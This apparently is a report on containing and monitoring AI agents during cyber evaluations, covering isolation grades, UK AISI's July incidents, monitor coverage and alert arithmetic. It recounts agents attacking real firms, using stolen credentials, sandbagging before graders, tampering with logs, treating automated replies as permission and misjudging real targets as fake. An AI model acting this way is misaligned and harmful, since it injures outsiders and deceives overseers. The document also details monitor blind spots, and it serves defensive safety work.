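The agents in the 2026 cases could reach outsiders only because their test machines had a route to the internet, whether by design, by mistake or through a shared server. Testers can arrange that route in roughly five ways, listed below from least to most realistic. Each arrangement also makes it easier than the one before for an agent to reach people who never agreed to take part in a test.

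### Five grades of isolation

The strictest arrangement is an air-gapped machine, which has no cable or radio link to any other network. An agent on it can do no damage outside the room unless a person carries something out. Testers can learn whether a model solves self-contained problems, such as finding a flaw in a program stored on the machine. Frontier models are hard to test this way because they run on large clusters of specialised chips, and developers guard the weights (the numbers, learnt in training, that make up the model). Outside testers therefore usually reach a model over a network. A government that wanted a true air gap would need the developer to hand over the weights, or would have to seal off part of the developer's own data centre. Staff could still defeat the gap by plugging in a cable for an update, or by opening a file from the agent on an ordinary office computer.

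The usual compromise is a virtual machine, a computer imitated in software, with no network access. One physical server can host many of them. The agent's commands run inside the virtual machine while the model runs elsewhere, and the harness passes text between the two. Testers learn much the same as they would from a disconnected machine, but they can also estimate how often a behaviour occurs, because they can run thousands of copies and delete each one afterwards. However, the isolation depends on settings, and people get settings wrong. Anthropic's tests with Irregular were supposed to be isolated in this way, but The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* attributes the break-ins that followed to the faulty test environment. OpenAI's sandboxes did lack internet access, but they shared a server that had it.

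Agents may also try to break out of the imitation computer. In March 2026, UK AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures how well they do this. OpenAI has since stopped relying on any single barrier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines around those sandboxes, and a perimeter that cuts the entire cluster off from the internet. With that perimeter, one wrong setting on one machine should no longer connect an agent to the internet.

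A simulated internet is a closed network filled with imitation companies, websites and people, so testers can watch how an agent treats outsiders without putting real ones at risk. Building even part of one is slow. UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, an imitation of a single company's network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra defeated it in all 12 of its runs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists what the network lacked, including human defenders, real users and the cloud services that most organisations now depend on. The isolation itself also made the target less realistic, because UK AISI turned off some of Windows' own protections that worked badly inside nested virtual machines.

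Mistakes in a simulation can make its results unreliable. A wrong network setting gave the models access to more of Zero Energy's internal systems than UK AISI had intended. If a mistake lets a model reach systems outside the simulation, the model can also attack a real target that shares a fictional target's name. According to the software vendor Hexnode, OpenAI disclosed in August that a misconfigured test had let a model exploit a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company after a similar coincidence.

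With an allowlist, the agent can contact a short list of real addresses through a gateway that records its traffic, though the record is of little use if nobody reads it. This lets testers see how an agent works with real software and current documentation, which are hard to imitate well. But an allowlist controls where an agent goes more than what it does there. A site that offers code for download usually also lets users create accounts, comment and contribute, so a tester who allows it for downloads may unintentionally let the agent write to strangers unless the gateway blocks that separately. Lists also tend to grow, because staff add an address to get one test working and forget to remove it.

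When agents have open internet access, nothing at the network level contains them. UK AISI gave agents this access in its July tests, and they acted against real people and projects. The institute was using seven models to compare an existing simulated network with a new one, according to its incident report. The agents had to find protected data inside the simulation. OpenAI, whose model took two of the reported actions, says that the institute enabled live access so that agents could download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope, but it did not include rules for using the internet. UK AISI thinks this omission may have contributed to the agents' actions. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that there was no network sandboxing at all. Because UK AISI had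 also switched off the models' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

### The argument for realism

UK AISI had a serious reason for wanting realistic conditions. The argument has three steps:

1. Models may act differently when they recognise a test.
2. Artificial settings are easier to recognise than real ones.
3. Findings from artificial settings may therefore not carry over to real use.

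There is good evidence that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and respond accordingly. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) lists strategic underperformance and sabotage of evaluations among behaviours that models had already shown in test environments. OpenAI's July agents held back correct answers for days because they believed a grader would read their records. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded.

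Testers usually worry that a model will behave better when it believes it is being tested, but Anthropic's cases suggest that it can also behave worse. Claude Mythos 5 acted once it decided that the internet was fake, the internal research model stopped once it judged its target real, and Opus 4.7 carried on regardless. Three models are too few to establish a rate, and their runs came to light because something went wrong. But the cases do rule out any simple correction, such as assuming that models always behave worse in the real world than in a test.

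The claim that artificial settings are easier to recognise has mixed support. In April 2026 UK AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation running it and one of the human operators, and worked out when the institute had done some of its research. Evidently, a sealed machine can contain plenty of clues. But a live connection does not guarantee that an agent will recognise the real world. Mythos 5 had a working connection to the real internet and decided that it was fake. Abdullahi reports in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that UK AISI could not determine whether the agents in its July tests understood that they were dealing with the real world. The task may reveal the test as much as the machine does, since few ordinary users ask a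 model to break into a network and retrieve a hidden string.

Testers can also fail to notice that a model has recognised a test. They can check the model's reasoning, but this shows only what the model writes down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening. In May 2026 Apollo Research argued that evaluators need "white-box" access, which covers a model's inner workings as well as its answers, because a model's awareness that it is being tested can undermine security assessments.

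Whether findings carry over depends on what the tester wants to find out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a successful attempt at a task proves that the model has at least that much ability. Testers can then make statistical predictions about similar tasks from the same set, but it is unclear how far the ability extends to other contexts. The absence of misbehaviour in a test is even weaker evidence. Six days after publishing its system card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

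Artificial tests can still give useful warnings. The Decoder reports that all five frontier models in one set of UK AISI's simulated hacking tasks tried to get round the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6%, and it also took unsanctioned actions in the live tests. Cheating on an exercise is much less serious than acting against someone outside the test, but in both cases an agent breaks the rules when following them proves difficult, so the simulated results would have been a fair reason to expect trouble with live access.

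The argument therefore justifies distrusting reassuring results from artificial settings. It gives much weaker support for giving the agent live internet access, because the agent may not believe the connection is real even when it is.

### The people outside the test

A realistic test can harm people who gain nothing from it and do not know it is happening. In UK AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and Hexnode notes that a human maintainer rejected it. The safeguard in that case was someone outside the test. To ask for the maintainer's consent beforehand, the institute would have had to know which project the agent would choose.

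Supporters of live testing reasonably reply that customers will give these agents internet access anyway, and that it seems better for a government institute to discover dangerous behaviour than for a hospital to. UK AISI similarly says that it exists to uncover such behaviour in a controlled evaluation before more capable models are in wide use. The July tests did reveal something that sealed machines had not. But the evaluation was not controlled where it involved strangers, and switching off the classifiers made the agents more dangerous to those people than the versions customers use.

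Testers can also make a test more realistic, to some extent, without putting outsiders in more danger, because realism depends on what the agent perceives and the danger depends on what it can reach. A convincing simulation with no connection to outside systems gives testers most of what they want from a live network. Somebody has to build it, and it will be less faithful in places, but testers can improve a poor simulation and run it again, while they cannot undo a break-in at a real company.

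### UK AISI's changes of October 2026

UK AISI has moved in this direction. After reporting the July events in August, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to making three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, says the institute has now made all three.

The institute tightened controls on internet access. It had originally given agents access because a human attacker would have the same tools, but in a small number of runs the agents used it against real systems. The institute's later published tests suggest how strict the controls can be. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute as saying it ran every Zero Energy evaluation with the internet off.

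It also introduced real-time monitoring, so that staff can learn of a problem during a run. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian report on the same tests, says that UK AISI separately monitored the models' actions to keep them within the limits of the test.

The third commitment was to reassess the design of the evaluations and the environments they run in. This is probably the hardest of the three to complete, because the design has to discourage agents from leaving the test without making the test so artificial that the institute learns little from it.

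The National Cyber Security Centre supported several UK AISI teams in this work, which covered the institute's security and how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations. The centre also helped review the security architecture of Zero Energy. The arrangement makes sense because UK AISI's main expertise is in AI, and cyber agencies have long dealt with securing networks that contain a skilled intruder.

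UK AISI calls the work so far a first phase, and in October it could resume most, but not all, of its evaluations. The Zero Energy results, published in December, show that setup errors can still occur. The institute had misconfigured the simulated network, which gave the models an easier starting position. Mathur reports that the institute will strengthen the isolation in the next version and test models from starting points both inside and outside the simulated company. The error had no reported effect on anyone outside because the network had no internet connection, whereas a comparable misunderstanding at Anthropic led to break-ins at three organisations. Because people will continue to make such errors, this contrast is a strong argument for a second barrier that does not depend on the first.

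### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated supply chain

UK AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how far a simulation can replace live targets. The institute tested the model before its public release in September, with the cyber classifiers off, to see whether it would carry out a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested. In such an attack, the intruder tampers with software that other people use, so that the harm spreads when they install it.

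Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes a test of GPT-6 Astra in a sandbox with no internet access. The researchers gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task, and it then proposed attacking targets outside the scope of the test. In the runs where it carried the attack through, it chose a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it and used false identities to win the trust of a simulated reviewer, who approved the change.

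GPT-6 Astra completed an attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When UK AISI then used stricter instructions that limited the model to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Vague instructions therefore cannot explain all of the behaviour, although the word "occasionally" suggests that clearer ones helped.

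Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented many of the attacks, but the headline percentage does not show how many. The requests also give an operator a chance to intervene before an attack, provided that they reach a person.

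The result shows that the model can carry out the whole sequence against simulated people, and that it will sometimes do so without being asked. Because all three models faced the same kind of test, the comparison between them is more reliable than any single percentage. But a model that recognised the simulation more easily might have attacked more or less often for that reason alone. UK AISI calls simulation awareness the main limitation of its results.

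The 29.2% figure does not show how often Astra would attack real projects. UK AISI says only that it is "possible" the model could attempt this outside a simulation. The figure also does not describe the public version, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such activity.

In other tests, which used realistic browsing and office settings, OpenAI found that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. Astra did search for credentials more often. The newer model therefore looks safer than its predecessor in one simulation and more dangerous in another. Both findings may be correct, because one test involved office work and the other gave a hacking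 agent that was stuck an opportunity to cheat. A government that relied on only one of these tests would have ranked the two models wrongly for the other setting.

A simulation also covers only the failures its designers thought to include. UK AISI found that information from earlier incidents was a valuable guide to what to test, but called the search for new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question".

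### Preparation before a run

The first two practices in the US agencies' October document cover what an operator does before an agent starts. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes an assessment that the document is the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests.

The first practice covers technical controls, starting with least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the information, systems and tools that its task requires. Where they can, operators should build machines for a single run and destroy them afterwards. This would have helped at OpenAI, where agents could find notes that earlier agents had left on a server that remained after their runs ended. Necessary network traffic should go through a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway. The agencies call for special attention to copying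 a model's weights and to running a model where nobody is monitoring it. Either could let an agent continue after its operator had stopped the original run.

The agencies also want operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, the National Law Review reports. They recommend having people and AI systems attack the controls before use ("red-teaming"), but say AI should do this only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems. The condition is sensible, because an agent instructed to escape a faulty sandbox may succeed. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models continuously trying to reach the internet from its research systems, so these tests carry some risk of the escapes they are meant to help prevent.

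Operators should score the severity of possible incidents, hold drills, give outsiders a way to report problems, and bring in independent auditors. They should also do a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and go ahead only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs.

Frontier developers carry out so many runs that some such allowance is unavoidable. But a false assumption in a shared assessment would affect every run that relied on it, as the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular affected several. Requiring leaders to be satisfied is also a weak test, because a company in a hurry may be easily satisfied. The government's recommendations also permit allowlisted internet access during training. OpenAI, which has experienced a serious incident, has adopted a stricter rule and now believes that the responsible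 approach is to train frontier models with no live access at all.

Apollo Research had proposed an order for such tests a year earlier, in its October 2025 memorandum to US defence and intelligence agencies. It advised them to begin in controlled environments and then repeat the tests in operationally realistic ones, starting with limited permissions, unclassified information and little possible effect on the real world, and raising the stakes gradually. If a model behaved worryingly, agencies would return it to the controlled setting for closer study. They would decide beforehand what results they expected, which makes it harder to explain away a bad one. They would also test whether their controls could contain a model that misbehaved, since the earlier tests might have missed something even if the results were clean.

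This is a better plan than making a single, permanent choice between realism and containment, but July 2026 showed that "low stakes" can be hard to judge. UK AISI's agents were on the internet for a modest reason, to download tools, yet the stakes were high because of everything else they could reach from there. An agency that adopts Apollo Research's sequence should therefore judge each stage by the worst the agent could do with its access, whatever the task.

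### A specification for a government facility

A government test facility built on this evidence would have the following features:

1. It has no internet connection by default, and the barrier surrounds the whole cluster. Before each batch of runs, staff try to reach outside addresses from inside the test environment. Neither a contractor's assurance nor a sentence in the prompt counts as isolation.
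2. Every run gets new machines. Agents share no service on which they can leave files or messages, unless the test is about how agents cooperate.
3. Permanent staff maintain a simulated internet with imitation code-sharing sites, companies and people, and check invented names against real ones. They base scenarios on real incidents and remove clues that agents have used to recognise a test. Government evaluators have an advantage here, which UK AISI pointed out in 2024: they can draw on national security expertise that outside testers lack.
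4. Testers vary the realism deliberately. They run the same scenario in a plain version and a convincing one, with loose and strict instructions, and with requests for permission granted, refused or ignored. A large gap between versions would show that a result depends heavily on the setting. Developers provide white-box access so that testers can look for recognition that a model does not put into words.
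5. A person with the authority to stop the run watches the alerts and receives the agent's requests for permission.
6. An official who is not responsible for delivering test results approves each risk assessment. The approval lapses when the model, the network or the contractor changes.
7. Live access comes last and in stages. The gateway first allows downloads from a short list of addresses and blocks everything else. Attacks on real systems are limited to machines that the facility owns or whose owners have agreed in writing, and no agent gets open internet access while its cyber classifiers are off.

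## Watching an agent while it runs

A person with the authority to stop a run can use it only if they know what the agent is doing. Of the US agencies' ten practices, practice 3 covers monitoring for unexpected activity and practice 4 covers checking and protecting the monitors. According to the National Law Review, the agencies want operators to monitor four layers: the model, the harness, the host machine and the network.

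### One tool call at four layers

In the earlier invented example, an agent needs data from behind another firm's login, finds an exposed password and uses it. The call begins as text, in which the model writes some reasoning, perhaps noting that a configuration file contains a password, and then a request to run a command. This text is the only layer that can contain a reason for the action. It also exists before the command runs, so a monitor that reads it in time could block the call. But the text cannot show whether the command ran or what it did.

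Operators who buy a model may see less of its reasoning than its developer does. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic has summarised its models' reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4. The aim is to stop others from training copies on the full text. A hospital or government agency that ran such a model would therefore be monitoring a summary of its reasoning.

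The harness receives the agent's requests and can log the exact command, the time, the result and any request it refused. This log is a good record of what the agent asked for but a weaker record of what happened next, because one command can start a program that makes thousands of connections, and the harness may log only that command.

A harness also records nothing about agents that run outside it. In a case at Anthropic described by ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The company did not log that employee's AI use. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff learnt about the sub-agents from the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

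The command runs on the host machine, whose operating system can record every program that starts, the files it opens and the account it uses. Here the host records would show a program reading the configuration file and then opening a connection. They therefore cover activity that the harness did not log. However, they are bulky and reveal little about purpose, since an agent that opens a configuration file to repair it leaves much the same trace as one looking for passwords. An agent with administrator control may be able to alter the records. If the operator destroys the machine after the run, as the agencies recommend, the records are lost unless software has been copying them elsewhere.

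At the network layer, a gateway records which outside addresses the machine contacted, when, and how much data passed. Encryption usually hides the content, so a login with a stolen password looks like any other visit to the site. But if the machine should have no internet access, a single entry shows that something is wrong. Anthropic says that both it and Irregular could have reviewed their network logs more thoroughly. The gateway's log would have been less help at OpenAI in May, when agents were leaving notes for one another on an internal server they had permission to use.

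Investigators need all four records and a way to match them, which requires a common identifier for each run and synchronized clocks. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) describes the logging architecture that CISA published in August for civilian federal agencies. In that guidance, CISA warns that a fully connected log source can still be useless if its data arrive late, lack important details or have unreliable timestamps.

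### The identity layer

The other firm's server also logs a successful login, but attributes it to the employee whose password the agent used. This record belongs to the identity layer, which consists of accounts, passwords, permissions and access tokens (strings of characters that let a program in without a password). It may be the only trace of the agent that the victim has.

The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar criticises the agencies for leaving this layer out of practice 3.2, which lists the other four. He points out that when a company uses a vendor's agent, the vendor holds the trajectory. The company still holds the audit logs of its own cloud, code and data systems, and can use them to establish what each agent normally does. Those logs are also independent evidence, because the receiving system, not the agent, writes them.

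The criticism is right about the list, but the agencies did not ignore identity altogether. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that they refer readers to NIST IR 8587, a CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens. They also tell operators to revoke credentials that an agent has accessed. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and test agents, which usually have the trajectory.

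Even so, those organisations would benefit from monitoring which credentials their agents use. OpenAI's agents were using strangers' Hugging Face credentials on 26 May, and the company eventually connected its agents with the July break-in through stolen credentials. An operator can treat any use of a credential it did not issue or approve as crossing a limit, so staff do not have to decide whether the agent's hacking looks normal for the test.

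To apply the rule, an operator must know which credentials it has issued. Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers with security incidents, advised organisations in slides for NIST's May workshop to catalogue a system's "non-human identities" before anything goes wrong. These include service accounts, keys that programs use to call other programs, and tokens that pass permissions from one service to another. Each agent also needs its own credential, because if ten agents share one service account, the operator cannot tell from the log which of them acted.

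### A written boundary and a few traps

Monitors need something to compare an agent's activity with, so the agencies ask operators to define a security boundary and a scope of action for each agent. A written boundary might well have changed the advice at OpenAI on 27 June that the ExploitGym run could continue. If it had limited agents to attacking the target programs in their own sandboxes, the on-call staff would have found it much easier to judge whether the run could continue.

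A useful boundary would list the addresses an agent may contact, the credentials it may use, the outside parties it may communicate with, and the actions that need a person's approval. The operator should give the agent the same list. Anthropic's prompts in the Irregular tests set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden text they had to retrieve. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The monitor's copy of the list seems more important than the agent's, since it still works when the agent misreads or disregards its instructions. No list will cover every implicit limit, so monitors also have to look for conduct that nobody thought to forbid.

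The agencies also suggest canaries. For example, an operator might put a fake password in a folder the agent has no reason to open for its task, and set up an alert to staff if anyone tries to use it. The alert doesn't depend on interpreting the agent's reasoning or guessing its motive. False alarms should be rare, because there is almost no legitimate reason to use the password.

But a canary works only where someone has put it, so it will miss an agent that leaves by another route. An agent that searches every file for an error message may open the planted file innocently, so an attempt to use the password in it is much better evidence of rogue behaviour than opening the file. Capable models may also recognise bait, so operators should change their canaries regularly and keep the details away from agents, including out of any notes left by earlier agents.

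On a sealed machine, a small program can keep trying to contact an outside address and alert staff if it succeeds. Such a program would probably have exposed the mistake in the Irregular tests within minutes, without anyone reading a transcript.

### How much the monitors read

Operators need both live monitoring and later review. A live monitor checks each step as the agent takes it, so it can prevent damage, but it has data from only part of the run and may have to decide within seconds. A later review can cover the whole run and compare it with thousands of others, but by then any damage has happened. According to MeriTalk, participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is an argument for live monitors that can act without waiting for a person.

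Neither kind helps with traffic it does not read. Anthropic uses two models to review its internal traffic after the fact, and according to ai.rud.is they cover very different shares of it:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent harnesses | Output only | All |
| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
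| Consequential tool calls from common coding harnesses | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The blogger adds that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

At that rate, a monitor that picked whole runs at random would have about a 1.2% chance of picking any of the six runs in Anthropic's first three cases. Picking individual exchanges works better for long runs. In a run of 1,000 exchanges, the monitor would have roughly an 86% chance of reading at least one, though that one could easily be harmless. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to catch rare behaviour, though it is a reasonable way to estimate how often common behaviour occurs.

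### Why most alerts would be false

A monitor that read everything would face a different difficulty, because incidents are rare. Anthropic reported six affected runs out of 141,006 in its July review.

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of affected runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average it would flag 5.94 of the six affected runs. It would also flag 1% of the 141,000 harmless runs, which is 1,410. The share of alerts that are real is then:

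5.94 ÷ (5.94 + 1,410) = 0.0042, or about 0.4%

A reviewer would have to open nearly 240 alerts to find each real one. Catching every affected run would add only 0.06 true alerts, so improving this ratio depends mainly on lowering the false-alarm rate. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could raise no more than 5.94 false alarms in 141,000 harmless runs, a rate of about 0.004%.

| Arrangement | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
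|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, 1% false alarms | 5.9 | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| One monitor, 0.1% false alarms | 5.9 | 141 | 4% |
| One monitor, 0.004% false alarms | 5.9 | About 6 | About 50% |
| Two monitors in turn, each with 1% false alarms | 5.9 | 14 | 29% |

Second-stage review helps because the second monitor starts with a small pool in which incidents are much more common. If the second monitor is as accurate as the first, it passes on 5.88 of the real alerts and about 14 of the 1,410 false ones, so people read about 20 cases, of which nearly a third are real. The stages can use different methods, such as a keyword search followed by a model, or a model followed by a person.

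That result assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If the second shares some of the first one's weaknesses and dismisses only 90% of the false alarms, 141 remain and the share of alerts that are real drops to 4%. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the agencies recommend using several monitor models, ideally from different families, to check one another. The second stage also cannot catch an incident that the first one missed.

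Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later and far larger two-stage search, covering roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

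The second stage had to be extremely selective. If Claude had wrongly passed on 1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had 92,000 to read. Keeping that number to 1,000 would have required a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%. In routine monitoring, Anthropic's second stage sends about 50 trajectories a week to its researchers, according to ai.rud.is. Reviewers' time probably limits the number of alerts an operator can handle at least as much as the software does.

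All the percentages in the worked example are illustrative. Nobody has published a catch rate of 99% or a false-alarm rate of 1% for a monitor reading these runs, and real monitors often raise alerts on single steps instead of whole runs. The six affected runs are only those that Anthropic found in July. The 141,006 were runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, so the rate in ordinary office use may be very different. Four of the six were attempts at the same task, which makes the estimated rate even less reliable.

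The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on which runs the operator monitors. In UK AISI's July tests, 10 of 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions. The same hypothetical monitor would have raised about ten real alerts and one false alert, so about 90% of its alerts would have been real. An operator with few reviewers should therefore concentrate on the runs most likely to go wrong, such as those with internet access, weakened safeguards or tasks that may be impossible, and use a cruder check on the rest.

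The arithmetic leaves out runs that never reach the monitor, which it can't flag however accurate it is. Anthropic's fourth case shows this gap. The July search missed transcripts that an AI agent had failed to locate, and staff came across them only in August while assembling material for METR.

### Testing the monitors

Operators can measure a monitor's false-alarm rate by reading its alerts, but to learn what it misses, they have to test it on cases where they already know the answer. One method is to mix records of past or staged incidents into ordinary traffic and count how many reach a reviewer.

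Anthropic's large scan was in effect a small test of this kind, and it found all four known incidents again. With only four incidents, a method that catches half of all incidents would still find every one about once in 16 attempts. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the scan, so the result gives limited assurance about unfamiliar kinds of incident.

The agencies want operators to have both people and AI systems attack the monitors, and to assume that anything a monitored model writes may contain an exploit aimed at the monitor. This precaution matters most when the monitor is a language model, because it reads text the agent has written. ai.rud.is reports that a METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic did not specify the remaining weaknesses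 in the public version of its report. That seems right, although it means outsiders cannot judge how serious they are.

Monitors can also fail without anyone attacking them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that, between May 2025 and April 2026, switched off both the filters on traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback contractors and the log of what those filters would have caught. The filters targeted misuse by people, not rogue agents, but in either case a broken monitor can look the same as a week with no incidents. Sending a harmless test event through every monitored route each day would show whether the monitor was working. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies also ask operators to have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, so that agents do not keep working unmonitored.

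### Logs the agent cannot reach

Reviewers can trust a log only if the agent had no way to change it. The tampering that Wijk and colleagues found at OpenAI makes this a practical concern. The agencies ask operators to ensure that agents cannot access or interfere with monitoring processes and logs. In practice, each layer should send its entries immediately, under an account the agent cannot use, to a separate system that accepts new entries but no changes or deletions.

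Tamper-proofing preserves whatever the log received, true or not. If an agent falsely writes that it finished a task and touched nothing else, the log will keep that false statement. The Mitiga executive advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim. Help Net Security reports that CISA's architecture similarly treats the outputs of AI used by defenders as "derived data", not as authoritative records of events. An operator that saves a monitor model's summary and discards the underlying log has therefore lost the evidence.

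It also has to keep the log long enough. TechRadar reports that companies typically keep logs for 90 days, while Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. CISA's federal baseline is six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones. Anthropic's staff found a January break-in in August, at least three months after a 90-day log would have lost the records. Under the federal baseline, investigators could still have retrieved them, but might have had to fetch them from slower storage.

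### Written reasoning as evidence

Reasoning is often the most informative part of a trajectory. Host and network records could not have shown Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real.

However, the case for relying on such text has weakened. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability (how well an observer can detect a model's misbehaviour from what it writes and does) had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. This fits the wider decline that UK AISI found. A catch rate measured on last year's model may therefore overstate how much misbehaviour the same monitors would catch in this year's, so operators should retest their monitors with each new model.

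An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor when nothing suggests that the agent intends to deceive. Claude Mythos 5 decided that the internet was fake because the system clocks read 2026 and it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the security of the sites it visited. When automated scanners began installing its malicious package, it decided they were part of the exercise. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", which The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify the model's actions. A monitor that accepted the reasoning would have made the same mistake, but comparing it with the list of addresses contacted would have shown that the package registry was real.

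Questioning a model afterwards is less reliable still. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that during the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6, the possibility that the target belonged to an unrelated third party appeared in 1% of the model's blocks of reasoning, all clustered around one point. When Anthropic questioned the model later, 79% of its answers were that the system had been built for the exercise, and 21% were that the machine was real but still part of the exercise. It never gave the correct answer, that the machine belonged to an unrelated third party, even though that possibility had briefly appeared in its reasoning during the run.

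In the same run, the model accidentally made its task impossible by giving the target a duplicate network address. It then tried to leave the task eight times and could not. These repeated attempts were a clear warning, and a simple rule in the harness could have alerted someone after the second or third, before the model looked for another way to finish.

Incriminating reasoning should therefore carry more weight than innocent reasoning. A reviewer has good grounds to act if a model writes that its target is real and carries on, but learns little if the model writes nothing suspicious. A sensible rule would allow an alarm to be raised on reasoning alone, but require records from the harness, host or network before anyone dismisses an alarm.

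### What NIST heard, and what it plans

NIST Internal Report 8621, published in November 2026, covers a May workshop in which more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society took part. Participants described a gap in conventional monitoring between what network and account logs record and what an agent is doing. This led to a technical priority that ExecutiveGov calls "reasoning-layer telemetry", a continuous record of the reasoning and execution steps that ordinary security tools do not capture. Given the evidence about written reasoning, such a record would be valuable mainly alongside the other layers.

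Participants also raised the difficulty of reproducing AI incidents. This makes complete logs more important than in conventional computing, where an investigator can often restore a system and watch the fault recur. Even if an agent chose the same steps again, the websites or other agents it dealt with might have changed. Investigators can rerun the task many times to see how often something similar happens, but they cannot count on recovering the original sequence. The log therefore has to record that sequence as it happens, along with the exact model version, its settings and every tool result.

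Those records are often split between companies. The model's developer, the cloud provider and the firm that supplied the harness may each hold part of the trajectory, and a government that bought the agent through a reseller may have no contract with any of them. ExecutiveGov reports that participants wanted purchasing contracts to include audit rights and commitments to provide evidence. MeriTalk notes a tension with privacy, because prompts, outputs and records of tool use can contain sensitive information about people unconnected to the incident. Technical measures alone cannot solve either problem. An operator can restrict who reads the logs and record each access, but it still has to keep the logs to be able to investigate an agent's conduct.

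NIST plans to examine how logging and monitoring should change, and may update SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs. The changes could cover events in a model's life cycle, telemetry, the origin of data and models, and forensic evidence. Its incident guide, SP 800-61, is also due for revision. Nelson (2026) points out in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that the current version does not assume defenders use AI, but responders without AI could not have read the 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's second stage.

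NIST has set no deadlines for any of this. Agencies that buy or test agents in the meantime will have to specify which layers their suppliers must log, how long they must keep the records, and who may read them.

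## Detecting rogue agents on the open internet

An operator watching a test knows that an agent is running and has a record of its actions. If an agent acts against someone outside the test, that person has only the traces it left on their systems, such as a login, a series of commands or a suspicious software contribution. An observer has to infer from those traces that an AI acted, and then that nobody told it to.

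Speed, persistence and odd reactions to text can all suggest that an AI is responsible, but establishing whether anyone instructed it requires seeing what its operator wrote, which victims almost never do. In July, Hugging Face worked out that an autonomous agent had broken in, but not whose agent it was or what its operator had asked for. Those details came four days later from OpenAI's records.

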